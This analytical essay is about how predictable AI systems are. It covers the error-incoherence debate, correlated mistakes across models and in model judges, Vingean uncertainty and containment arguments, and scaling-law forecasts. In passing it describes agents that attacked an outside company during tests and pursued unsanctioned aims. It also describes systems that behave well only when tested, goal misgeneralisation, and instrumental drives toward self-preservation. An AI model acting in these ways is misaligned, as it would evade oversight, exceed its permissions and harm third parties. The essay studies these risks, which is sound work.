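In a blog post about their work, Hägele and colleagues give the example of an industrial accident in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their measurements support a forecast of such accidents only if variance is a sign of confusion and bias is a sign of a wrong goal, and neither can be safely assumed.

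If a model gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times, all of its error is bias, but it probably just lacks the knowledge and has no unintended goal. RobertM makes the same objection to the bowl experiment, where the smallest models missed the lowest point because they lacked the skill to reach it.

A system can also pursue a wrong goal in only some of its runs. Suppose an agent given the same task ten times stays within the rules in seven runs and attacks an outside company in three. By the squared-error formula, its error-incoherence is 0.7, even if it planned each attack carefully over several hours. In the Hugging Face attack and AISI's tests, agents pursued unsanctioned aims through long series of deliberate actions. Comparing only final outcomes across runs does not measure that kind of consistency.

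In their replies to RobertM, the researchers accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that they had not studied whether errors within a single run are consistent with one another, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. A later version of *The Hot Mess of AI* changed "incoherence" in the abstract to "error-incoherence". The abstract still includes the forecast of industrial accidents.

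Error-incoherence also does not measure how often a system fails. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence would be close to 1, but RobertM argues that this does not rule out the model pursuing goals against people's interests. The researchers replied that this would still be a better position, because the model's bad behaviour would be less consistent across copies and over time. That seems right for harm that takes sustained effort, such as a plan carried out over months, but it helps little when a single action is enough, such as deleting a hospital's records.

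They also disagreed about a system that behaves well whenever it is tested and pursues its own goal the rest of the time. The researchers count this as bias because the system reliably produces an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM answers that such a system would look harmless when measured. Both can be right, because the bias would exist but a test could not detect it.

One commenter on RobertM's post defends a weaker version of the forecast. A system that was very good at achieving outcomes but had the wrong goal would have little reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures would count somewhat against this picture. The commenter calls this evidence extremely weak, and the experiments can't support a much stronger claim.

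Hägele and colleagues point out a further limit themselves. They can measure bias only where there is a well-defined right answer, such as the correct option or a program that passes its tests. For safety questions with free-form answers, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how far they were from what anyone intended. They also divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

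The first term, bias_mesa, is the gap between what the model does on average and what its training rewarded. The second, bias_spec, is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe bias_spec was negligible in their tasks. They expect bias_spec to dominate where the training objective is poor, because greater capability should shrink both the variance and bias_mesa but not bias_spec. Specification gaming would then make up a growing share of the remaining errors, so they want more research on it.

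Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that regulators should not base policy on these results. Kinne accepts that answers become more scattered on hard tasks, but describes another type of failure, "epistemic drift", in which a model passes its standard checks while its answers gradually move away from the truth. As evidence that one-off checks are not enough, Kinne cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices, in which 43% of recall events came within a year of authorisation. A recall can have many causes, so this does not show that drift is common. Drift would also appear as ordinary bias if the model's answers were compared with up-to-date correct ones. But Kinne is right that people often use AI where nobody has such answers, and an experiment on one fixed model cannot show what happens after its developer updates it.

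Random errors may also have several causes that need different remedies. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its instructions wrongly. Testers could tell these causes apart by first repeating the instruction just before the critical step. If the agent still fails, they could prompt it to look for more information. If that doesn't help either, it would suggest that the agent is weighing its instructions wrongly. The post predicts that lost instructions are the most common cause, but does not report a test of this.

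### Different models, same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared different models with each other, whereas the experiments so far compare a model with itself. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and one from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford benchmark. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

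| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models made more similar errors. In the HELM data, Kim and colleagues' figures imply that two models from different companies share about 60% of their wrong answers if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. The effect was smaller on Hugging Face, where the share rose from about 40% to 45%.

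Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They adapted κ, the measure of error consistency between image classifiers and people, which counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. Their version, κₚ, counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It keeps the formula (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), but *o* is now the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions, and *e* is the value of *o* expected from unrelated models with the same accuracies. With four options and 80% of each model's probability on the right answer, two unrelated models would agree on 65.3% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3). If two models with that accuracy agree on 75%, κₚ is 0.28.

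Shared errors are hard to detect when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Differences in accuracy explain part of this, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

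Some of the agreement may come from the tests rather than the models. If an answer key is wrong, good models will tend to choose the correct option, and the test will record a shared mistake. Questions that every model gets wrong are the most suspect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 such questions among more than 12,000 put to 37 models. All 37 chose the same answer on some of them, but on others their answers were not much more alike than chance would produce. A faulty key might explain the complete agreement, but it probably doesn't explain why nearly every pair of models that Kim and colleagues compared agreed more often than chance would produce.

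### How one model can vary more while models fail more alike

These findings don't conflict, because a model can give the right answer on some attempts and, on others, the same wrong answer that every other model is prone to give. For example, two pairs of models might answer a question whose right answer is A.

| Pair | What each model answers | Error-incoherence of each model | Same wrong answer when both are wrong |
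|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | One always B, the other always C | 0 | Never |
| Stronger | Both A 70% of the time and B 30% | 0.7 | Always |

The stronger models vary more between attempts, yet someone who knows one model's mistakes can predict the other's. Training on similar text may cause this if it rules out most wrong options and leaves one that still seems plausible.

*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), a working paper on liability for expert services that use AI, assumes that greater capability removes errors peculiar to one model faster than errors that models share. Suppose every model fails on the same 2% of cases, and a given model also fails on 8% of the rest. Shared errors then make up about 20% of that model's errors. If the 8% falls to 1%, the model's total error rate drops from 9.8% to 3%, but the shared portion rises to about 67% of its errors. Bauer bases the assumption on Kim's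 and Goel's results, but those studies measured how similar models' errors are, not how quickly each type disappears. Errors peculiar to one model are also not necessarily random, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

A newer test with 15 models suggests that shared errors are still common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting better ones may explain some of that gap.

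## Can a system more capable than its observers be predicted?

In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Its programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, and during a game they didn't know which move the program would make next. A short argument suggests that they could not have known:

1. If they could predict every move Deep Blue would make, they could play as well as Deep Blue by always making the move they predicted.
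2. They could not play as well as Deep Blue.
3. Therefore, they could not predict every move.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI safety and mathematics website Arbital, extends this to any agent that tries to predict a more intelligent one. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it and told him that nobody else could write it either.

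The principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach and the predictor has no help from a machine. In tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategies plays perfectly, so the second premise is false. The conclusion also rules out only predicting every move, not predicting most of them. A good player might guess 90% of an engine's moves. That player would guess all 40 moves of a long game correctly only about 1.5% of the time, and could still lose by playing the guessed moves, because one bad move can be enough to lose a game.

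### Why the winner is easier to predict than the moves

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue gave up the ability to predict its particular moves but had good reason to expect that those moves would lead to winning positions. The term "Vingean uncertainty", associated with Yudkowsky, describes this combination. As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

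A thought experiment shows how an observer can be unable to predict Deep Blue's moves yet still expect it to win. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the observer writes down a probability for every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On any given turn, the observer assigns the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. This is because Deep Blue chooses its moves by calculating where they lead, which the observer cannot do. A move the observer thought unlikely is probably better than the observer realised if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

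People rely on the same kind of prediction in daily life. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Like the passenger in a driverless car, he doesn't know the route but is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if they had started in another part of the city.

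A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objects that coins, which aren't intelligent, behave this way too. Nobody can predict one toss, but about half of many tosses will be heads. However, coins and drivers differ when something goes wrong on the way. If the first 600 of 1,000 tosses all come up heads, the best forecast of the number of heads rises from 500 to 800, because later tosses don't make up for earlier ones. A driver who misses a turn makes up for it by taking another route.

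Confidence in the result also depends on how far the system's skill exceeds what the task requires. A beginner who plays Deep Blue can be almost certain of losing. Kasparov lost to it by one point over six games, so the winner of any single game was much harder to predict, even though Deep Blue's aim and method were the same.

### The edge of the chessboard

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a beginner on the board, because it will find moves the beginner would never have considered, but it is easy to contain in the wider world, because the beginner knows it won't reach out and upset the board. A narrow system can therefore be far more capable than its observers at its task without being able to surprise them in ways that matter outside it.

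Observers can measure this difference. If they gave probability *q* to what then happened, their surprise is −ln *q*, the same formula as the loss used to train a language model. With 20 legal moves, an observer who gives each one a probability of 5% will have a surprise of ln 20, or about 3.0, whichever move the program plays. If an observer never thought of an action, they gave it a probability of zero, and their surprise is infinite if it happens. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who would not have found a trackball surprising but might not have foreseen voice control. Reserving a probability of, say, 5% for "something else" keeps the surprise finite but doesn't help anyone decide what to guard against.

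A chess program stays within the game because its search considers only legal chess moves. Yudkowsky warns that every computer is also a physical object in a complicated world. He imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. An ordinary game program doesn't search for such actions. But when an evolutionary search for an oscillator was free to use any physical effect that raised the score, it produced a radio receiver.

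A coding agent has no list of legal moves, and people who can see what a capable agent is doing may still not understand why it would work. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the tenth century who wants to cool a house. That person might think of diverting a stream through the living room, but would not expect an air conditioner to work even after seeing its exact blueprint, because the design depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. An inspector who approves an agent's plans one at a time could face the same difficulty.

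A system can surprise its observers without being more intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky points out that a less capable system may search among options that people find hard to think about. The amateurish program that beat KataGo is an example. A system's unpredictability therefore depends both on how it differs from its observers and on how far it exceeds them.

When a system has no fixed domain, engineers also lose their usual way of checking a design. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare AI with a nuclear reactor, whose builders list what could go wrong inside it, such as a failed valve, and make each event harmless. Nobody can make such a list for a system that works in thousands of settings. They conclude that the designers would have to define good behaviour by its consequences, for example as any action that does not lead to harm, and then verify what the system is trying to do. They admit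 that this may sound like an engineer's promise that an aeroplane is very safe when he has no idea how it will fly.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents the chess argument as a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Suppose a person could accurately predict all of its decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. So nobody can precisely and consistently predict its specific actions, even if its goals are known.

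The weakest step in Yampolskiy's proof is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system must be as smart as the system. Someone with a copy of a chess program can run it on the same position and see its next move without understanding it. A reader of Arbital makes a similar objection, that a person could in principle do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but accepts that this would take far too long. If a program examines 100 million positions for one move and a person can check one per second, the move will take the person more than three years. A second computer removes this difficulty, which is why Arbital limits the principle to predictors without machine aid. Yampolskiy's proof includes no such limit, so it holds only if "a person" means a person working without a machine.

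Running a copy of a system to predict what it will do is most useful for narrow systems. It works for an image classifier or a chess program that doesn't use randomness. To match a language-model agent's behavior, a copy would need the same random word choices and the same replies from every website, program and person the agent deals with, and some of those replies don't exist until the agent acts. The copy can also do harm while it runs, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

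The proof also rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that some decisions will be unpredictable, but not which ones or how many. For example, a person can safely predict that a superintelligence would know the answer to 2 + 2. Yampolskiy writes that statistical predictions can still be better than random, and compares them to predicting a physical process without following each atom. He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it, but gives no measurements to support this.

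Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible forever. That conclusion needs a further premise, because the proof concerns specific actions, while safety depends on their consequences. A passenger who can't predict the turns may still know that the driver won't go off a bridge. The proof also doesn't depend on a system being general. Yampolskiy's examples of systems whose makers could not predict each decision include Deep Blue and AlphaZero, and nobody regards their unpredictable moves as dangerous.

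### Better models of the world

Some researchers restate the argument in the terms of reinforcement learning. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy chooses the action with the highest expected value in every situation:

*v*\*(*s*) = max over *a* of E[*R* + γ · *v*\*(*s*′)]

Here *v*\*(*s*) is the value of situation *s*, *a* is an action, *R* is the reward it earns and *s*′ is the situation that follows. E means the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. To estimate this average, an agent needs a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. The researchers argue that an agent more intelligent than its observers must have a better world model than they do, and that the observers would have to capture that model to predict the agent's policy.

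They also give a proof by contradiction. Suppose agent B is less intelligent than agent A but can predict A's behaviour. B's world model is worse than A's, yet B would have to predict accurately what A's model contains. They regard this as a contradiction and conclude that B cannot exist.

The proof fails because a world model can be worse overall without being worse about everything. For example, A may know 1,000 facts about a city and B only 900 of them. If A's choice of route depends on ten facts that B also knows, B can predict the route exactly. If the choice depends on a road closure that only A knows about, B will probably predict the wrong route. B may also have studied 500 of A's earlier journeys, and A's greater knowledge of the city doesn't make B's knowledge of A any worse.

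A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that observers will fail to predict a decision when it depends on something they don't know. This probably happens more often as systems learn more. The researchers consider the objection that B might use a simpler or faster method than A does, and answer that training already favours fast and simple world models, which leaves little room for a shortcut. That answer is reasonable if the goal is to predict everything A does, but predicting only whether A will delete a certain file doesn't require reproducing A's whole world model.

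The researchers extend the argument to goals. In the formula, the value of a situation depends on what the agent expects to happen next, so a better world model makes the agent's values harder to predict too. But these values are estimates of future reward, while the agent's aim is whatever earns the reward. A stronger chess program's estimates of its winning chances are harder for beginners to predict, but its aim is still checkmate.

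They also argue, independently of the proof, that the more capable an agent is, the further a slight error in its aim will take it from what its makers intended, and the more damage it may do. Predictions of its aim therefore have to become more accurate as capability grows, even if they don't become harder to make.

### Certain safety and probable safety

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) argues from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. An AI could be designed to run any program it receives and harm people if that program stops. A perfect safety checker for all AI systems would have to predict whether this AI will cause harm, and so whether any given program stops. Turing's proof shows that this is impossible,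 so no such checker can exist.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest on AI risk, object that the same reasoning applies to calculators. No method can decide for every possible program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. A checker only has to work on the program in question. Alfonseca and colleagues agree that people confidently use billions of programs without any formal guarantee, but think it is not obvious that this confidence should extend to superintelligence.

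The calculator reply works best when harmful behaviour cannot depend on an arbitrary program, as with a calculator, which runs only its own fixed routines. A coding agent often downloads and runs programs that nobody has checked, so, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, its developers have to show separately that these programs can't make it do harm.

In their own argument, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that an intelligent system can't know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple method could predict with certainty whether its decisions would be safe, the system could apply the method to itself and learn the answer in advance, so they conclude that no such method exists. They accept that someone else might still predict the decision from outside, for example by studying the system's workings in detail, but they expect this to take more computation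 than the decision itself. They worry that a predictor that complex might be intelligent enough to need a predictor of its own. They grant that a complex predictor without general intelligence would avoid the problem, but nobody has shown how to build one.

The argument doesn't apply to probabilistic predictions. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a system could predict many of its own decisions without working through them, as a person can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. But they rule out proof of safety. Because the stakes are so high, they would accept probabilities only with a guaranteed margin of error, and they know of no method that provides one for systems of this kind.

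They also cite the good regulator theorem, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. A controller for an advanced AI might then be as complex and dangerous as the AI. But a fuse protects a house from overheated wiring without modelling the appliances, because it only has to prevent one kind of outcome. Whether safeguards for AI can be that simple depends on how many kinds of outcome they have to prevent.

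### What observers can rule out

Observers can often rule out a class of actions even when they can't predict which action a system will take. *Strong uncontainability* gives an example from chemistry. People know enough about chemical reactions to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. This confidence comes from knowledge of chemistry, so it doesn't weaken as the agent becomes more capable.

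Actions are harder to rule out in domains that people understand less well. *Strong uncontainability* gives human psychology as an example, because it is complicated and people keep discovering surprising ways to exploit it. The entry also leaves open whether anyone could be, at best, closer to 20% or 80% confident that a computer with restricted connections really contained an advanced AI. Even the designers of computer networks often don't know about every fault in them.

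Physics also limits what a more capable system can foresee. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. After about ten days, weather forecasts are less accurate than historical averages. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends useful forecasts by only about ten days. A superintelligence could not eliminate the error, because no measurement is perfectly precise. So observers can rule out any plan that requires an exact weather forecast for a day next year.

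Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over long periods. But a system can have a large advantage without perfect foresight, since it can react to what people do or rely on statistics. A system that responds to unpredictable events will also be harder to predict, although those events limit what it can achieve.

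### Knowing the aim

To predict that he will reach the airport, Yudkowsky has to know that the friend driving him wants him to catch his flight. He must also trust that the friend will keep that aim for the whole journey, plans well enough and knows the city. If the friend secretly intended to go to the beach, good driving would make the prediction more likely to fail.

A chess engine meets these conditions unusually well. The rules define a win, programmers build the engine to look for one, and nothing that happens during a game changes that aim. The remaining doubt is whether the engine plays well enough to win. KataGo's aim was equally well known, but it lost to the attackers trained against it.

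*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would pursue. If its designers can give it a stable goal, observers can predict that it will pursue that goal, and more skilfully as it becomes more intelligent. If the agent is a detailed copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although copying or later changes could corrupt them. If observers don't know its goal, they can still predict the means that would serve almost any goal, such as surviving long enough to achieve it. Bostrom expects this last method to work better for more intelligent agents, because they will be better at recognising which means help them. Critics dispute how many of the means he lists serve most goals.

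The first method works for a chess engine but is unreliable for a language-model agent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers train such systems rather than writing a goal into them, so the goal may misgeneralise, as it did in CoinRun. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. Outside the maze, with access to red paint, it might start painting the ground red.

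Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it circular to infer an agent's aim from its behaviour and then use that aim to predict its behaviour. If "it wants to help people" only summarises what the agent has done so far, it gives no independent reason to expect the same in a new situation. This objection is too strong for familiar situations, where past behaviour is often a good guide. It matters much more in situations the agent has not met before, which are common when its domain is open-ended.

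A language-model agent's aim is also less certain to stay steady than a chess engine's. It may differ from one run to the next, which is one reason a model's error-incoherence can be high. It may also change within a run if the agent loses track of an instruction or follows one found on a web page. People usually know what they asked the agent to do, and it often does it. How confident they can be that it will depends more on how often similar agents have done as asked in similar conditions than on an understanding of its aim.

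## Forecasting what a model will be able to do

Developers forecast what a planned model will be able to do from the results of smaller ones. The most reliable forecasts of this kind use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources that go into training it. Kaplan and colleagues fitted them to language models in 2020. If *C* is the amount of computation used in training, the loss *L* follows a power law:

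*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

The loss cannot fall below *E*, however much the model is trained, because text is never completely predictable. *A* and α are numbers fitted to small training runs. Formulas of the same shape relate loss to the number of weights or the amount of training text. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare these resources to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. If a developer increases them all together, the loss falls steadily, but too little of one limits the benefit of the others.

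In an invented example, a developer trains one small model with 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and gets a loss of 4.0, then another with 10²⁰ and gets 3.2. If the floor, *E*, is 0, each hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 0.8 (α is about 0.05), so a run with 10²⁴ operations should reach 3.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 2.05. If *E* is 1.5, only the part of the loss above 1.5 shrinks. That part fell from 2.5 to 1.7, a factor of 0.68, so the forecast is 1.5 + 1.7 × 0.68 × 0.68, or 2.29. A third small run with 10²² operations would help to show which value of *E* is right, because the first predicts a loss of 2.56 for that run and the second predicts 2.66. Ganguli and colleagues report that real losses stay very close to the fitted line over several orders of magnitude.

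### One task or thousands

An image classifier does one task, so a forecast of its average loss is close to a forecast of how well it will do that task, at least on pictures like those in its training data. A language model's loss is an average over everything in the test text, from recipes to mathematical proofs. Few users care about that average, because they want to know whether the model can do their own task.

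A language model can improve greatly at one task while its average loss barely changes. Models process text in fragments called tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and the probability the model gives to those answers rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss on them falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but this lowers its average loss across all tokens by only 0.000045. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a single day.

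"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three examples of abilities that appeared abruptly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the version with 13 billion managed 8% and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU at every size below 6 billion weights, where guessing would earn 25%, but the 280-billion-weight model scored 60%. The share of a Google model's programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase.

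Some abilities stay unknown even after training because nobody has tried the input that brings them out, so forecasters have no test scores to extrapolate. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, used a version of GPT-3 adapted for role play, but players found they could get the model to discuss any subject.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues named these jumps "emergent abilities" in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in its account of the dispute, describes an ability as emergent if models perform at random up to some size and then do much better than random. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might only appear sudden because of how researchers score the answers. Many benchmarks count an answer as correct only if every token is right, so errors compound across tokens as they do across the steps of a long task. The table below assumes that each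 token is right or wrong independently of the others.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance that a ten-token answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row. A model that improves steadily from 50% to 70% accuracy per token still seems unable to do it. Improving further, to 90% and then 99%, raises its success rate from near zero to 90%, although nothing inside the model has changed suddenly. Anyone who had predicted the loss per token could have calculated the score on whole answers, but the prediction has to be precise. A forecast of 95% accuracy per token, give or take three points, is consistent with scores on whole answers from 43% to 82%.

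This arithmetic explains part of GPT-3's jump in addition. If each digit of a three-digit sum is right or wrong independently, getting 8% of whole answers right corresponds to getting about 43% of digits right, and 80% corresponds to about 93%. Accuracy per digit therefore roughly doubles, instead of rising tenfold, for a model 13 times as large. That is still a big change, and a person who needs the sum needs every digit to be right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. For forecasting, whether the ability is called emergent matters less than whether anyone was taking the finer measurement before the jump.

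Du and colleagues tested the mirage explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice benchmarks using accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and the squared error. All three measures stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, then improved. Scoring each question as right or wrong therefore can't fully explain why improvement begins at a threshold. They propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Under that definition, forecasters would track loss rather than size, but they still couldn't use the definition to predict where the threshold for an untested ability will be.

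Another explanation concerns how researchers ask the questions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's capacity to learn a task from a few examples in the question. If they are right, researchers might forecast many apparently separate abilities at once by forecasting in-context learning.

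### Predicting benchmark scores before training

Researchers have since concentrated on the more practical question of how well small training runs can forecast a large model's benchmark scores. The usual method first converts the planned computation into an intermediate measure, such as the average log-probability of the right answer, and then converts that measure into accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a single formula that goes straight from computation to accuracy. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the length of the text the model receives with the question, and reports that its formula also worked for models it had not been fitted to, over a thousandfold range of computation.

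Such formulas fit some tasks much better than others. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss with this formula:

*y* = *a* × e^(*cx*) + *b*

Here *y* is the score, *x* is the loss on a chosen sample of text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted numbers. Scores improved smoothly enough to follow the formula closely on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, they fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear line, or showed no trend.

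Small choices by the researchers also changed the results. On one question-answering test, which of two training collections seemed better depended on whether researchers measured loss on web text or on program code. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer options. On a third test, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% therefore partly reflects how researchers currently run these studies, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may raise it.

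*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that uses the training histories of open models to learn how accuracy tends to develop. On 66 tasks its forecasts missed by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, and the network also worked on model families it had not been trained on. It needs a record of a model's accuracy so far, so it probably helps more during a training run than before one. A two-point miss also matters more near the top of the scale, because a model that scores 96% makes twice as many errors as one that scores 98%.

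All these methods forecast from pre-training, but much of a current model's ability comes from what its developers do afterwards. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that, as a result, models with similar amounts of pre-training computation can have very different scores. It therefore estimates the scores near the top of the range for each amount of computation, instead of the average. The top scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a dangerous ability is within reach.

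### How forecasts have fared

Broad averages have been the easiest to forecast, at least recently. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading score rose from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through those two scores gives 165.9 for 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee puts Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The match is this close partly by luck, since each score is uncertain by several points. If o1-mini's true score was 133, the low end of its range, the line would give about 170.

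An earlier forecast would have been much less accurate. Epoch AI finds that the index rose by 14 points per year after o1-mini and its sister model introduced long reasoning before answering, but by only 6 per year among models without it. Adding 6 points per year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June 2024 score of 130 would have given a forecast of about 143 for September 2026. That would have been 23 points too low because developers found a new method.

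The trend in loss has had a similar break. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity (average loss per token) of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward. Over nine months, the old trend would have predicted a fall of 0.02, while the new trend gives 0.12. A scaling law predicts loss from resources, so forecasting when models will reach a given loss also requires guessing how much developers will spend and what they will discover. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computation.

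The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although nearly three years separate them. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153. Nearly all of that progress must have come from post-training and long reasoning, neither of which the loss captures. Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits the sample is small.

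Scores on single benchmarks have risen far less evenly than Epoch AI's index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded a best score of 0.5% in March 2026 and, in a like-for-like setup less than six months later, 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Over roughly the same months, the leading score on the index rose from 159 to 166, which is about its usual rate. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A benchmark score stays near zero while the tasks are too hard for models and rises steeply once models can solve some of them, so a forecast of general ability that is off by a few months can be off by 50 points on one benchmark.

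A combined index also hides differences between abilities. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A software firm that chose by overall score would have picked Astra, the weaker of the two at software engineering.

Experts who forecast by judgement have tended to underestimate what AI models will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives expert forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores may be lower. However, the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good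 forecasting record) underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. The panel's forecasts varied widely, so some members were presumably much closer to the actual result.

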